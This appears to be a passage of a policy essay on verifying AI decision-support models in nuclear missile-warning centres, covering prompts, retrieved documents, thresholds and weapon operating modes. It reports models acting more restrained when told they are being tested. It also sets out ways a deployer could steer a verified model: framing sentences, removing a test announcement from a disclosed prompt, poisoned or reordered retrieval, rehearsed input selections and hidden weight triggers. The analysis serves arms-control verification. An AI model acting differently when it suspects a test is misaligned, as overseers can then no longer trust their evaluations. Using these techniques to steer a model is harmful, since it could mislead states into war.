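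A single sentence in the prompt had a large effect on newer models too. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that someone was testing its alignment with human values. This sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start the war.

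The sentence also changed which fact had the largest influence, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models to the number of civilian victims in 12. Most of this shift came from models giving less weight to success and domestic support. The evidence that they gave more weight to civilians was weak.

A model that recognises a test may act with more restraint than it will in State A's centre, so State B should test it with the centre's actual prompt and realistic data. Chupilkin tested only an explicit announcement, and subtler signs of a test may have less effect. State A could also disclose a prompt that includes such an announcement, then remove the announcement in use. State B's tests would then show a more restrained model than the one in use.

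The language of the prompt can matter as much as its content. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a strategy game between two invented countries. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. Its instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and that the enemy could not retaliate, but did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version, the country was certain to win without launching, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese.

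Touchent then kept the prompt in English and added an instruction to do all reasoning in a particular language. Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The two prompts differ in the language named, and neither instruction mentions force. The instruction to reason in English also seems to have more than doubled the original launch rate of 40%, although that comparison is between two separate experiments with 30 runs each.

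Prompting models in languages other than English did not reliably make them more cautious. In the same scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and every run in French or Portuguese. Language had no clear effect on five of the nine models, but four of those launched almost every time in every language, which left little room for a change. State A and State B may well work in different languages, so if State B tests the model with a translation of State A's prompt, the results could be seriously misleading.

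All of these questions except the wargame had a single turn. In a real crisis, the model's earlier recommendations and the enemy's responses become part of its later input. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another, over more than 300 turns in total. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so cautious that it lost every match against the other two models, and it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in only 17% of games. In games with a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time and won 75% of its matches.

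A deadline is easy to put in a prompt, and a missile-warning centre works under a real one. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and did not run the same scenario with and without one, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. The number of games is also small.

### How much the weights still determine

Five of the eight models in the benchmark showed no significant effect from the sentences about survival and a strategic strike, which counts against the idea that a deployer can easily talk any model into anything. The evidence is weaker for Claude, ERNIE and Qwen, three of those five, because the 95% confidence interval for each model's change lies entirely above zero. The changes for ERNIE and Qwen are significant before a correction for running 24 tests at once but not after it, while Claude's change narrowly misses significance even before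 the correction. The correction is appropriate, but a small effect seems more likely than none for these three models.

Gemini is the clearest case of a model that didn't respond. Its rate stayed at 13%, and the confidence interval rules out an average change of more than about 1.5 points. Yet in Chupilkin's experiment it reacted the most of all 20 models, with one sentence lowering its willingness to start a war from 27 to almost 0. Evidently, we can't infer much about a model's resistance to other sentences from its resistance to one pair.

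The choice of model makes a substantial difference. With identical prompts, the overall nuclear-option rate ran from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, a wider gap than any of the framing sentences produced. Verified weights would prevent State A from agreeing to run ERNIE and secretly running GLM, which, judging by the benchmark, would make its system considerably more aggressive.

But the same model can behave very differently when the whole prompt changes. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than one escalation answer in 10,000. In Touchent's game, it launched in all 90 English runs. Framing alone can't account for this, because the enemy in the game could not retaliate, the leaders expected victory, and a model may take a game less seriously than a crisis between real countries. Still, State A could put all of these conditions into a prompt, including false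 claims about the enemy. So even if the weights are the same, State B can't assume that a low rate on a public benchmark will hold in the warning centre.

Trained refusals might provide a firmer limit. If a model declined to recommend a launch whatever its instructions said, that limit would be in the weights, which the hash covers. The benchmark shows little evidence of such a limit. The eight models refused six times in about 380,000 responses, and one of those refusals was about whether Russia should join a nuclear test ban.

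Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, found somewhat better evidence that refusals can persist despite instructions. They gave 519 multiple-choice questions about US military law and ethics to 21 models, most of them small or fairly old. Refusals were uncommon, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some questions about when a unit may fire, even though the prompts included the rules of engagement. In these cases the models' training outweighed the prompt. The researchers did not try hard to make the models answer, so the results don't show how firm the refusals were. Touchent reports that several models refused a direct question about a nuclear strike but answered when the same decision was presented in a different form.

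State A would also have little reason to propose a model that refuses often. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure because an officer who needs an answer doesn't get one, and most armed forces would probably agree. Refusals aren't necessarily safe either, since they make the system harsher if the software around the model treats a missing answer as a reason to sound the alarm.

### What a published prompt proves

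State B could ask State A to publish its system prompt. A civilian precedent began with an incident at Elon Musk's company xAI. In the early hours of May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot xAI runs on the social network X. Users who asked about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's name changes received replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said the person responsible had bypassed its review process. The company had also blamed an unapproved edit that February, when Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

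xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish all its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Its account of the incident involves only the prompt. If that account is right, a hash of Grok's weights would have been the same before, during and after the incident.

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders criticise and test it. It also makes a later lie riskier, since an employee could reveal that the company was using something else. But publication doesn't prove that the text on GitHub is the text the chatbot loads when a user asks a question. Proving that would require evidence from the machine itself, such as a hash of the loaded prompt.

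A genuine prompt may also not reveal everything that shapes a model's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that the company may have retrained the model or adjusted its output probabilities. When someone called for openness about such controls too, an xAI engineer replied, "Good point".

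State B would be in a better position than Grok's users, because verified weights rule out retraining as the cause of a change. If the centre's recommendations changed while its published prompt stayed the same, State B could look for the cause in an undisclosed prompt, the other inputs or the surrounding software. But it would first have to notice the change. Grok's users noticed within hours because many people were asking Grok questions and the replies were absurd. A missile-warning centre has no public users, and if the prompt were edited carefully, each recommendation would look reasonable on its own.

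A rough calculation suggests that detecting such an edit could take months. Suppose State A secretly adds sentences that raise the centre's nuclear-option rate from 12.8% to 17.0%, the change that Jensen and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. State B knows from its own copy that the published prompt should give 12.8%. To have an 80% chance of catching the edit, with a 5% risk of a false accusation, State B needs about 430 recommendations, assuming the centre's warnings resemble the benchmark's questions and each answer is independent of the others. At three warnings a day, collecting them would take nearly five months, and State A would have to hand over every one.

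## Choosing which sensor data and documents the model sees

Even if State B could confirm every word of the centre's prompt, it would not know what evidence the model receives with that prompt. State A controls that evidence through its choices of sensor data and documents, which are S and R in the formula from the first section.

State A can change the inputs in four ways:

- **Fabricate them.** The centre's software inserts a radar track for a missile that doesn't exist.
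- **Omit them.** State B's notice of a planned test never reaches the model.
- **Delay them.** The notice arrives ten minutes after the model has made its recommendation.
- **Process them differently.** Software has to clean raw measurements before a model can use them. Calibration affects how bright a plume appears, resolution affects whether two nearby objects show up as one, and filtering removes signals that the software treats as noise.

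Fabrication is the riskiest of these for State A, because anyone who later finds the false record has proof of the lie, while omission and delay leave only true records. Processing may be the hardest to judge, since every warning system has to calibrate and filter its data. State A's engineers could often give a plausible technical reason for a setting that also makes launches look more threatening.

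### Misleading with true reports

Omission can mislead a perfectly rational reader even when every report that arrives is true. Suppose the centre starts from a 1% chance that State B is attacking, or odds of 1 to 99. Three alarming reports come in: a hot plume, a radar track and unusual radio traffic. Each is five times as likely to appear during an attack as at other times, so each multiplies the odds by 5. Two reassuring reports follow, the notice of a test and an image of State B's bombers parked as usual. Each of these multiplies the odds by 0.2. (This assumes that the reports are independent of one another, once we fix whether an attack is happening.)

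| Reports the model has seen | Odds of attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One alarming | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Two alarming | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| Three alarming | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| Three alarming, one reassuring | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| Three alarming, two reassuring | 5 to 99 | 5% |

The chance of attack is about 5% with all five reports and about 56% without the two reassuring ones, which is enough for a centre with a threshold of 50% to sound the alarm. Delay has the same effect if the model has to answer before the last two reports arrive. Processing can have a similar but smaller effect. If State A lowers the resolution of the image until nobody can make out the bombers, that report no longer shifts the odds, and the chance rises from 5% to 20% even though no report is missing.

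A reader who knew that five reports had come in, and that the centre passes on only the alarming ones, would infer that the other two were reassuring and return to 5%. The model can't do this unless its input indicates that reports are missing, and even then it may not draw the right conclusion. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small models on records that did not mention a certain item, asking whether the item existed. The right answer was "no" if the record was complete and "unknown" if it was not. With a plain prompt, the models wrongly answered "no" for 37%, 41% and 76% of the incomplete records. Explaining the rule reduced these errors to 27%, 13% and 45%. But when the type of source was the only clue that a record was partial, even the best model given the rule recognised this only 28% of the time.

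The warning centre could easily cause the same mistake. If the model receives ten documents and none mentions a test, it may conclude that State B announced no test, even though the announcement could be in a document it didn't receive.

### How retrieval picks documents

State A's archive may hold millions of pages, and the model has minutes to answer, so software selects a few passages for it to read. State A has a say in what counts as relevant at every stage:

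1. **Document store.** State A decides which documents go in and when to remove them. It could leave out State B's public statements on the grounds that they are propaganda.
2. **Index.** Software cuts the documents into passages and records what each one is about. A keyword index lists the words in each passage. A vector index uses a second neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. State A chooses that network, and a hash of the main model's weights doesn't cover it.
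3. **Query.** Something has to turn the sensor data into a search. A search for "hostile launch" will bring up different passages from a search for "announced test".
4. **Ranking.** The software scores each passage against the query. State A can add preferences, such as recent reports over old ones or its own agencies over foreign sources.
5. **Number of passages.** Only the top few go to the model, which never learns what came just below the cut.

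Air forces are already interested in such systems. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes an assistant that answers pilots' questions with passages from air-combat manuals. Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated its answers to five tactical questions, and the three models tested averaged between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. The relevance of the retrieved passages needed the most improvement, so choosing the right passages seems to be difficult even when nobody is trying to mislead the pilots.

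### How retrieved text changes a fixed model's answers

A single passage can determine whether a model answers a factual question correctly. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), five models received a wrong hint with each of nine questions. When the models also received the decisive evidence, none of their 180 answers repeated the hint. When they received only neutral passages, no model answered more than 6% of the questions correctly.

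The choice of documents can influence a model's answers more on questions of judgement. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models on 210 questions about contested public issues, using two versions of a store of about 52,000 documents. They added true passages arguing for one side of each issue to one version, and passages arguing for the other side to the second. Another model scored each answer as +1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against). Claude Opus 4.8 averaged +0.37 with one store and −0.33 with the other, a gap of 0.70. The gap for four other models ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. The added passages made up less than 0.6% of each store, but about 19% of the documents that argued about each issue.

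The software in this experiment ranked 50 passages per question and normally gave the model the top five. Yang and colleagues also tried picking two passages for each side and one neutral passage from the same ranked list. This reduced Claude's gap from 0.70 to about 0.12, with the same store, model and prompt. Keeping the original five passages and instructing the model to weigh both sides reduced it only to about 0.55. A published prompt that tells the model to consider all the evidence fairly should therefore give State B little reassurance.

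A model may be harder to sway about a missile warning than about a contested public issue, because there is a right answer about whether the warning is real. But PoisonedRAG, an earlier paper that Yang and colleagues cite, found that adding five fabricated texts per question to a store of millions of documents made a model give a chosen wrong answer 90% to 97% of the time.

If the model does its own searching, State A can influence what it reads by reordering the search results, without adding or removing any documents. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models search for studies on 200 medical questions over four rounds. They ranked the same studies once with supporting studies first and once with opposing studies first. The average direction of the evidence that the models read changed by about 0.24 on a scale from −1 to +1. What a model finds early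 affects what it searches for next and, if it can choose, when it stops. The 0.24 figure measures only the evidence read, so the models' final conclusions may have shifted more or less. An inspector could confirm that every citation in the model's report is accurate and still miss this influence.

Retrieval also affects refusals, which the previous section considered as a possible limit on State A. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and 9.2% with retrieval. Even when all five paragraphs were harmless, the figure was 7.9%. A single paragraph changed some models' behaviour, and adding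 more usually made it worse. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising documents, because developers mostly train models to refuse questions that come without documents.

A later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), partly supports this result. It controlled which documents the models received, to separate the effect of a document's content from the effect of having more text. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions. All five gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful information. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked that information, three of the models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Random documents produced the safest answers. The documents' content therefore seems to matter most, while the effect of harmless documents depends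 on the model.

The choice of model does matter. In An and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers was 0.3% without documents and only 0.7% with harmless ones. State B could run such tests on its own copy and insist on a model that still refuses unsafe requests when given documents. But it couldn't insist on a model that ignores its inputs, because a warning model is supposed to change its assessment when the evidence changes. A model that responded correctly to the three alarming reports in the odds example would still output 56%.

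### Trying out inputs in private

State A holds the weights, so it can run the model on any inputs in secret. Suppose it has 20 true reports about a likely crisis and the model will read five of them. There are 15,504 possible selections, and at one second per answer, a single machine could try them all in a little over four hours. State A could then pick the selection that most reliably leads to a recommendation to launch, and look for an ordinary retrieval rule that produces it, such as a preference for reports less than an hour old.

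State B could run the same search on its own copy if it had the same 20 reports. It doesn't have them and can't easily guess their contents, because they may include intercepted messages and satellite images that State A keeps secret.

Experiments on news rumours suggest that this kind of preparation works. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, selected and ordered truthful fragments to suggest claims that the fragments did not establish. Across 1,090 claims, 12 of the 14 models tested accepted the claims more than 65% of the time. On one of the six news events, models accepted the claims 77% of the time when the material had been composed, checked and revised, compared with 27% when it had been written with a single prompt. GPT-4.1-mini prepared all the material, which worked on models from several other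 developers. State A would have the further advantage of rehearsing on the exact model it intended to influence.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a majority vote among five runs would catch the mistakes, and separately whether another model would catch them by reviewing the runs' reports along with the original material. Acceptance stayed above 50% in both cases. Running several copies of the verified model therefore wouldn't protect State B much if they all received the same selection of reports.

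A model's trainer could also hide a trigger in the weights, an input that sets off behaviour inspectors have missed. If State A trained the model, it would already know which input to use.

A selection that worked in rehearsal may fail in a real crisis, because State A can't know in advance exactly what its sensors will report. This is less of a problem if State A controls the timing.

### What a distorted warning costs the deployer

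An official in State A might find all this absurd, since State A would seem to have no reason to feed bad data to a centre that exists to warn it of an attack. The stakes are high for both missed attacks and false alarms. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that a missed attack may make an enemy's first strike more likely to succeed. It also describes the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on.

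I find no good answer to this objection where the distortion is large and permanent.

If State A permanently removed reassuring reports, the centre would sound the alarm whenever the five reports from the odds example came in, and about 95% of those alarms would be false. Its officers would soon stop believing the alarms and might ignore a real one.

Smaller distortions reduce the quality of a model's decisions less. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored nine models' decisions from 0 to 1 in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts, then removed sentences at random. The best model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40% and 0.52 with 60%. Replacing 40% of the information with contradictory reports reduced the score to 0.48. The models did not become more cautious as information disappeared, and tended to fall back on simple comparisons such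 as troop numbers. State A could apparently lose a fifth of the text with little drop in average quality. Random deletion doesn't show how far removing a carefully chosen fifth could shift a recommendation, but in the odds example, removing two of the five reports turned a probable false alarm into a probable attack.

The objection also depends on State A relying on the verified system. State A could give its commanders a complete set of reports through another channel and send the distorted set only to the model that State B has approved. It would then lose little accuracy even if the distortion were permanent, although it would have to pay for two systems and keep the second one secret.

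A brief distortion is a more serious worry. If State A's leaders have already decided to use force and want a pretext, they need to mislead the model for only one night, and they know the truth themselves. They then have a recommendation from a system that their rival has approved, which could help persuade a legislature, allies or reluctant officers. Verified weights would make this pretext more convincing, because State A could invite State B to check the hash and rerun the model on the recorded inputs, and both checks could support State A's story.

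The Gulf of Tonkin incident shows how selected intelligence can support the use of force. On August 4, 1964, American officials believed that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two US destroyers, two days after a real attack on one of them. The United States launched air strikes the next day, and Congress then gave President Johnson broad authority to widen the war. Robert Hanyok was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the second attack never happened. North Vietnam's navy spent that night salvaging boats damaged in the earlier fight.

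According to Hanyok, the NSA's later summaries left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts and included genuine fragments taken out of context. The agency had also merged two unrelated messages into one translation, which became the administration's main proof of an attack. The summaries came after the crisis, so their omissions helped defend the decision to strike but can't have caused it. The strikes depended on the early reports, which contained serious errors of analysis and translation. Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the strikes without those reports.

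Hanyok found people at the NSA who wanted to support the Navy's account, but no conspiracy and no manufactured intercepts. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) adds that senior officials did not know about the gaps. Some of this remains in dispute. In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case against a second attack, but Hanyok (2006) explains in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* that Giles wrote the paper to refute some of the other statements.

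On Hanyok's account, the self-harm objection is weaker than it looks because it treats State A as a single person who both chooses the inputs and suffers from bad ones. In a real government, an analyst or contractor may select the reports and have different motives from the leaders who act on them, and those leaders may be misled as badly as State B.

The missing intercepts had been in the NSA's own files, and the agency kept Hanyok's study classified until 2005, 41 years after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. An accurate record of what the White House received would not have exposed the omissions. State B likewise could not tell from an accurate record of the model's inputs what had been left out, so it would also need signed sensor data and proof that nothing was missing.

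## Thresholds, rules and operating modes

Suppose State A does supply complete and honest inputs, and its model estimates a 60% chance of an attack. That estimate has no effect until another part of the system turns it into an action. The settings that control this step belong to G in the formula from the first section, and an officer could change many of them in seconds. One setting fixes the score at which an alarm sounds, and another determines whether a weapon waits for permission to fire.

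### What a threshold reveals about its owner

The model gives each case a score, with higher numbers for more suspicious cases, and the system acts on cases that score above a threshold. It can raise a false alarm, by acting on something harmless, or miss, by failing to act on a real threat. With the model and data fixed, State A can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Lowering the threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms.

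The best balance between false alarms and misses depends on how much harm each does. Suppose the score is a calibrated probability, so about 30% of the warnings with a score of 30% are real attacks. Let p be the probability that a given warning is of a real attack, C_FA the harm from a false alarm and C_M the harm from a miss, each compared with getting that case right.

- If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA.
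- If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_M.

Acting is cheaper when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

act when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. It is 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and 90% if the reverse is true. A warning centre needs several thresholds because the harm from each error varies with the action. Waking the duty officer for nothing does little harm, so a threshold of 1% might be sensible. A recommendation to launch might need 99% or more.

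State B can also apply the rule in reverse, treating a threshold as evidence of how State A weighs the two errors. It should ask whose harm State A has counted. Suppose State A's leaders think that a false alarm and a miss would harm their own country equally, and choose 50%. A false alarm could also lead them to attack State B. If the harm to State B would be eight times the harm to State A, counting both countries makes a false alarm nine times as harmful as a miss. That would raise the threshold to 90%, but State A has little reason of its own to make the change.

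This inference can fail. State A may have chosen the threshold to suit the number of analysts on duty, or a contractor may have left it at a default value. The scores may also be poorly calibrated, especially if conditions have changed since training.

### An example with a million tracks

A track is the record of one object that a sensor follows. Suppose State A's radars produce 1,000,000 tracks in a year, and 10,000 of them are hostile. The model's scores for harmless tracks are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores for hostile tracks are also normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation.

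These scores are easy to convert to probabilities. A score of x is e^(2x − 2) times as likely for a hostile track as for a harmless one. Multiplying that ratio by the initial odds of 1 to 99 gives the odds that the track is hostile.

| Threshold | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Share of flags that are false | Chance that a track exactly at the threshold is hostile | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, that justifies the threshold |
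|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 970 | 480 | 33% | 50% | 1 |
| 2.5 | 3,090 | 6,150 | 67% | 17% | 5 |
| 1.5 | 6,910 | 66,100 | 91% | 2.7% | 36 |

Changing one digit in a settings file lowers the threshold from 2.5 to 1.5. The system then catches more than twice as many hostile tracks, but it also raises almost 11 times as many false alarms, and 94% of the additional flags are wrong. The new threshold implies that State A considers a miss about 36 times as bad as a false alarm, up from about five times.

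In a quieter region, the same threshold produces a larger share of false flags. If only 100 of the million tracks are hostile, a track with a score of 2.5 has a 0.2% chance of being hostile instead of 17%, and more than 99% of the flags are false. So State B can't use the weights and the threshold alone to work out how often the system will be wrong. It also needs to know how common real threats are, and nobody has a good estimate of that for nuclear attacks.

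Because a centre with a lower alarm threshold is always harsher in the sense defined in the first section, two states could agree on a minimum threshold of, say, 90% without first agreeing on a list of scenarios. But State A could evade the minimum by raising the scores with a different prompt, a different selection of documents, or a line of code that doubles every score before the comparison. Doubling the scores would turn a threshold of 90% into one of 45%.

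### Reports of a changing threshold in Gaza

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, describes a targeting system whose users said they lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that a high rating made a person a potential target for assassination.

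A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more. B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. Under a broader definition, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

The cost formula could justify a lower threshold on slow days only if a shortage of aircraft or bombs had kept the threshold above its best level on busy days, because killing someone by mistake is no less serious when the list of targets runs short. If, as B. says, the demand for targets determined the threshold, an outsider who knew its value would have learned little about how the army weighed errors.

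The officers also said the army limited how many civilians it would accept killing along with each target. Two of them said this limit was 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks, whereas the army had previously allowed none. B. said the limit fell from 15 to 5 after a week and later rose again. For some senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

The officers said the army approved the wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. Even at that rate, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people marked by mistake. Such a check is valid only for the threshold in use at the time. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, which would normally reduce accuracy, as in the radar example. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*,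 from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that there has been no indication of a process for correcting the model during use.

One source said the team that trained Lavender had included civil defence workers in its examples of Hamas operatives. A hash comparison would detect a model retrained on a broader definition, but not a lower threshold, which can also put civil defence workers on the list.

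The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), it describes Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" that cross-references intelligence on militants, and denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It says that analysts must independently check each target, that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

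If that description is right, Lavender produces no score and has no threshold to lower. But +972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of a military data science centre, who described a tool that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that humans make the final decisions. The officer didn't name the tool, so it may not have been Lavender.

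Later reporting supports the claim about civilian deaths better than the claim that the army moved Lavender's threshold, which still rests mainly on B. In December 2024, the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that right after October 7 the army let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the earlier limits were zero or up to five civilians, and on rare occasions ten. According to Country News, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

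Later work has not settled that point. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That conclusion depends on how Lavender works, which the military disputes.

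*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, is not independent confirmation of the Lavender article, because Abraham also wrote that article and some of the testimony had already appeared in his earlier reports. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties, and doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe.

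Outsiders could at least observe the results of the strikes. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* mentions 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, and says the New York Times used the group's data to show the effect of the new rules. But State B might see no sign of a lower threshold in a missile-warning centre until the centre acted on a false alarm.

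### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Many weapon systems use written rules alongside or instead of a threshold on a model's score. One is Aegis, which the US Navy developed in the 1970s to defend ships against aircraft and missiles. A ship's crew programs it by entering if-then rules, called "doctrine statements", at a console (Montgomery, 2019, *Trust in the Machine*).

The rules sort tracks by several characteristics:

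- position, including range, bearing and altitude
- movement, including speed, course and how close the object will pass
- category: air, surface or underwater
- identity, and the reply to an electronic signal that asks an aircraft whether it is friendly

One hypothetical rule is to treat an air track as hostile if it is approaching at more than 600 knots, is within 20 nautical miles and gives no friendly reply. Changing the 20 to 40 would quadruple the area of sea the rule covers.

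Before a deployment, the crew learns about the likely threats in the region and writes rules for them. Montgomery says crews should update the rules when the ship moves to another region. Two ships with identical software may therefore treat the same aircraft differently, and both crews may have good reasons. An agreement that froze the rules would make the ships less safe and could make them more likely to fire on the wrong aircraft.

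Once Aegis has identified a possible threat, it can choose a weapon and launch it without human help, but the Navy doesn't allow this. The doctrine statements include a pause for human approval, and each ship has a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch that can disable the missile launchers. Because the switch is physical, State B couldn't learn its position from a copy of the rules.

Pausing for an operator's permission can leave a ship too little time to defend itself. Montgomery opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which supersonic missiles hit an American destroyer because its crew had set Aegis to wait for that permission. She argues that navies can't keep relying on human judgement as a safeguard when there are only seconds to respond. A commander who removes the pause in a crisis may only want the ship to survive, but the other side could easily take it as preparation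 for an attack.

Combat-system operators told Montgomery that they did not trust Aegis to act without a human decision, partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact. State B would find it even harder to predict the system's behaviour by reading the rules. If a crew can switch 20 rules on or off separately, there are more than a million combinations. State B would do better to enter invented tracks into a program that applies the current rules and see which ones the ship would fire at.

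### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence system, has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator is too slow or too unsure to act, the mode determines whether Patriot fires.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are more ordinary aircraft and more ambiguous tracks. As in the example of the quiet region, rules that suit one mixture of tracks can produce many more false alarms in another. Hawley, a psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, contributed to early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use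 it, but began to rely on it during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to direct every step.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley counts both losses among the war's 11 ballistic missile engagements, so almost one in five of those engagements hit a friendly aircraft. The units that shot down the F-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so once the system had classified a track as a ballistic missile, it could fire without anyone's approval.

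After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could launch until someone changed them to ready. Electromagnetic interference then created a false missile track on the radar. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he had forgotten, or did not know, that the units under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

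Neither setting alone would have caused the launch. Patriot could not fire in automatic mode with the launchers on standby, and in semi-automatic mode with the launchers ready, it would have waited for an operator. State A could therefore tell State B the truth about one setting and still give it a false idea of what the system would do. The tactical director's mistake also shows that a deployer's own officers may not know their system's effective policy.

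Settings were one cause, but Hawley also blames the Army for trusting the automation too much and preparing its crews poorly. A board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director, but Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

State A's warning centre could have a similar setting for what happens if the duty officer doesn't answer an alarm within a minute. Suppose the officer doesn't answer five of every 100 alarms in time. With one setting, the centre does nothing in those five cases, and with the other it raises the alert level, even though the model, the threshold and the officer are the same.

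### Which settings State A could disclose

Most of these settings are short, so length is rarely an obstacle to disclosure. State A will worry more about what State B could do with the information.

| Setting | Length | How an enemy could use it | What State A could disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating mode, and what happens if nobody answers | A few words | Attack faster than officers can respond | The setting itself |
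| Threshold for a severe action | One number | Plan an attack that scores just below it | A minimum value |
| Threshold for alerting officers | One number | Avoid attention altogether | Nothing |
| Limit on civilian deaths per strike | One number for each type of target | Place forces among more civilians than the limit allows | A maximum, or past values |
| Rules for classifying tracks | Many conditions that change by region | Use speeds and heights that the rules ignore | The types of condition, without the numbers |

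The operating mode is the best candidate for disclosure. The US Navy cleared Montgomery's paper for public release, even though the paper explains that ships wait for human approval and lists the characteristics that doctrine statements use. The error rate of the ships' radar, however, is classified. This suggests that a navy can reveal its usual mode and the general form of its rules without giving away much that an enemy could use.

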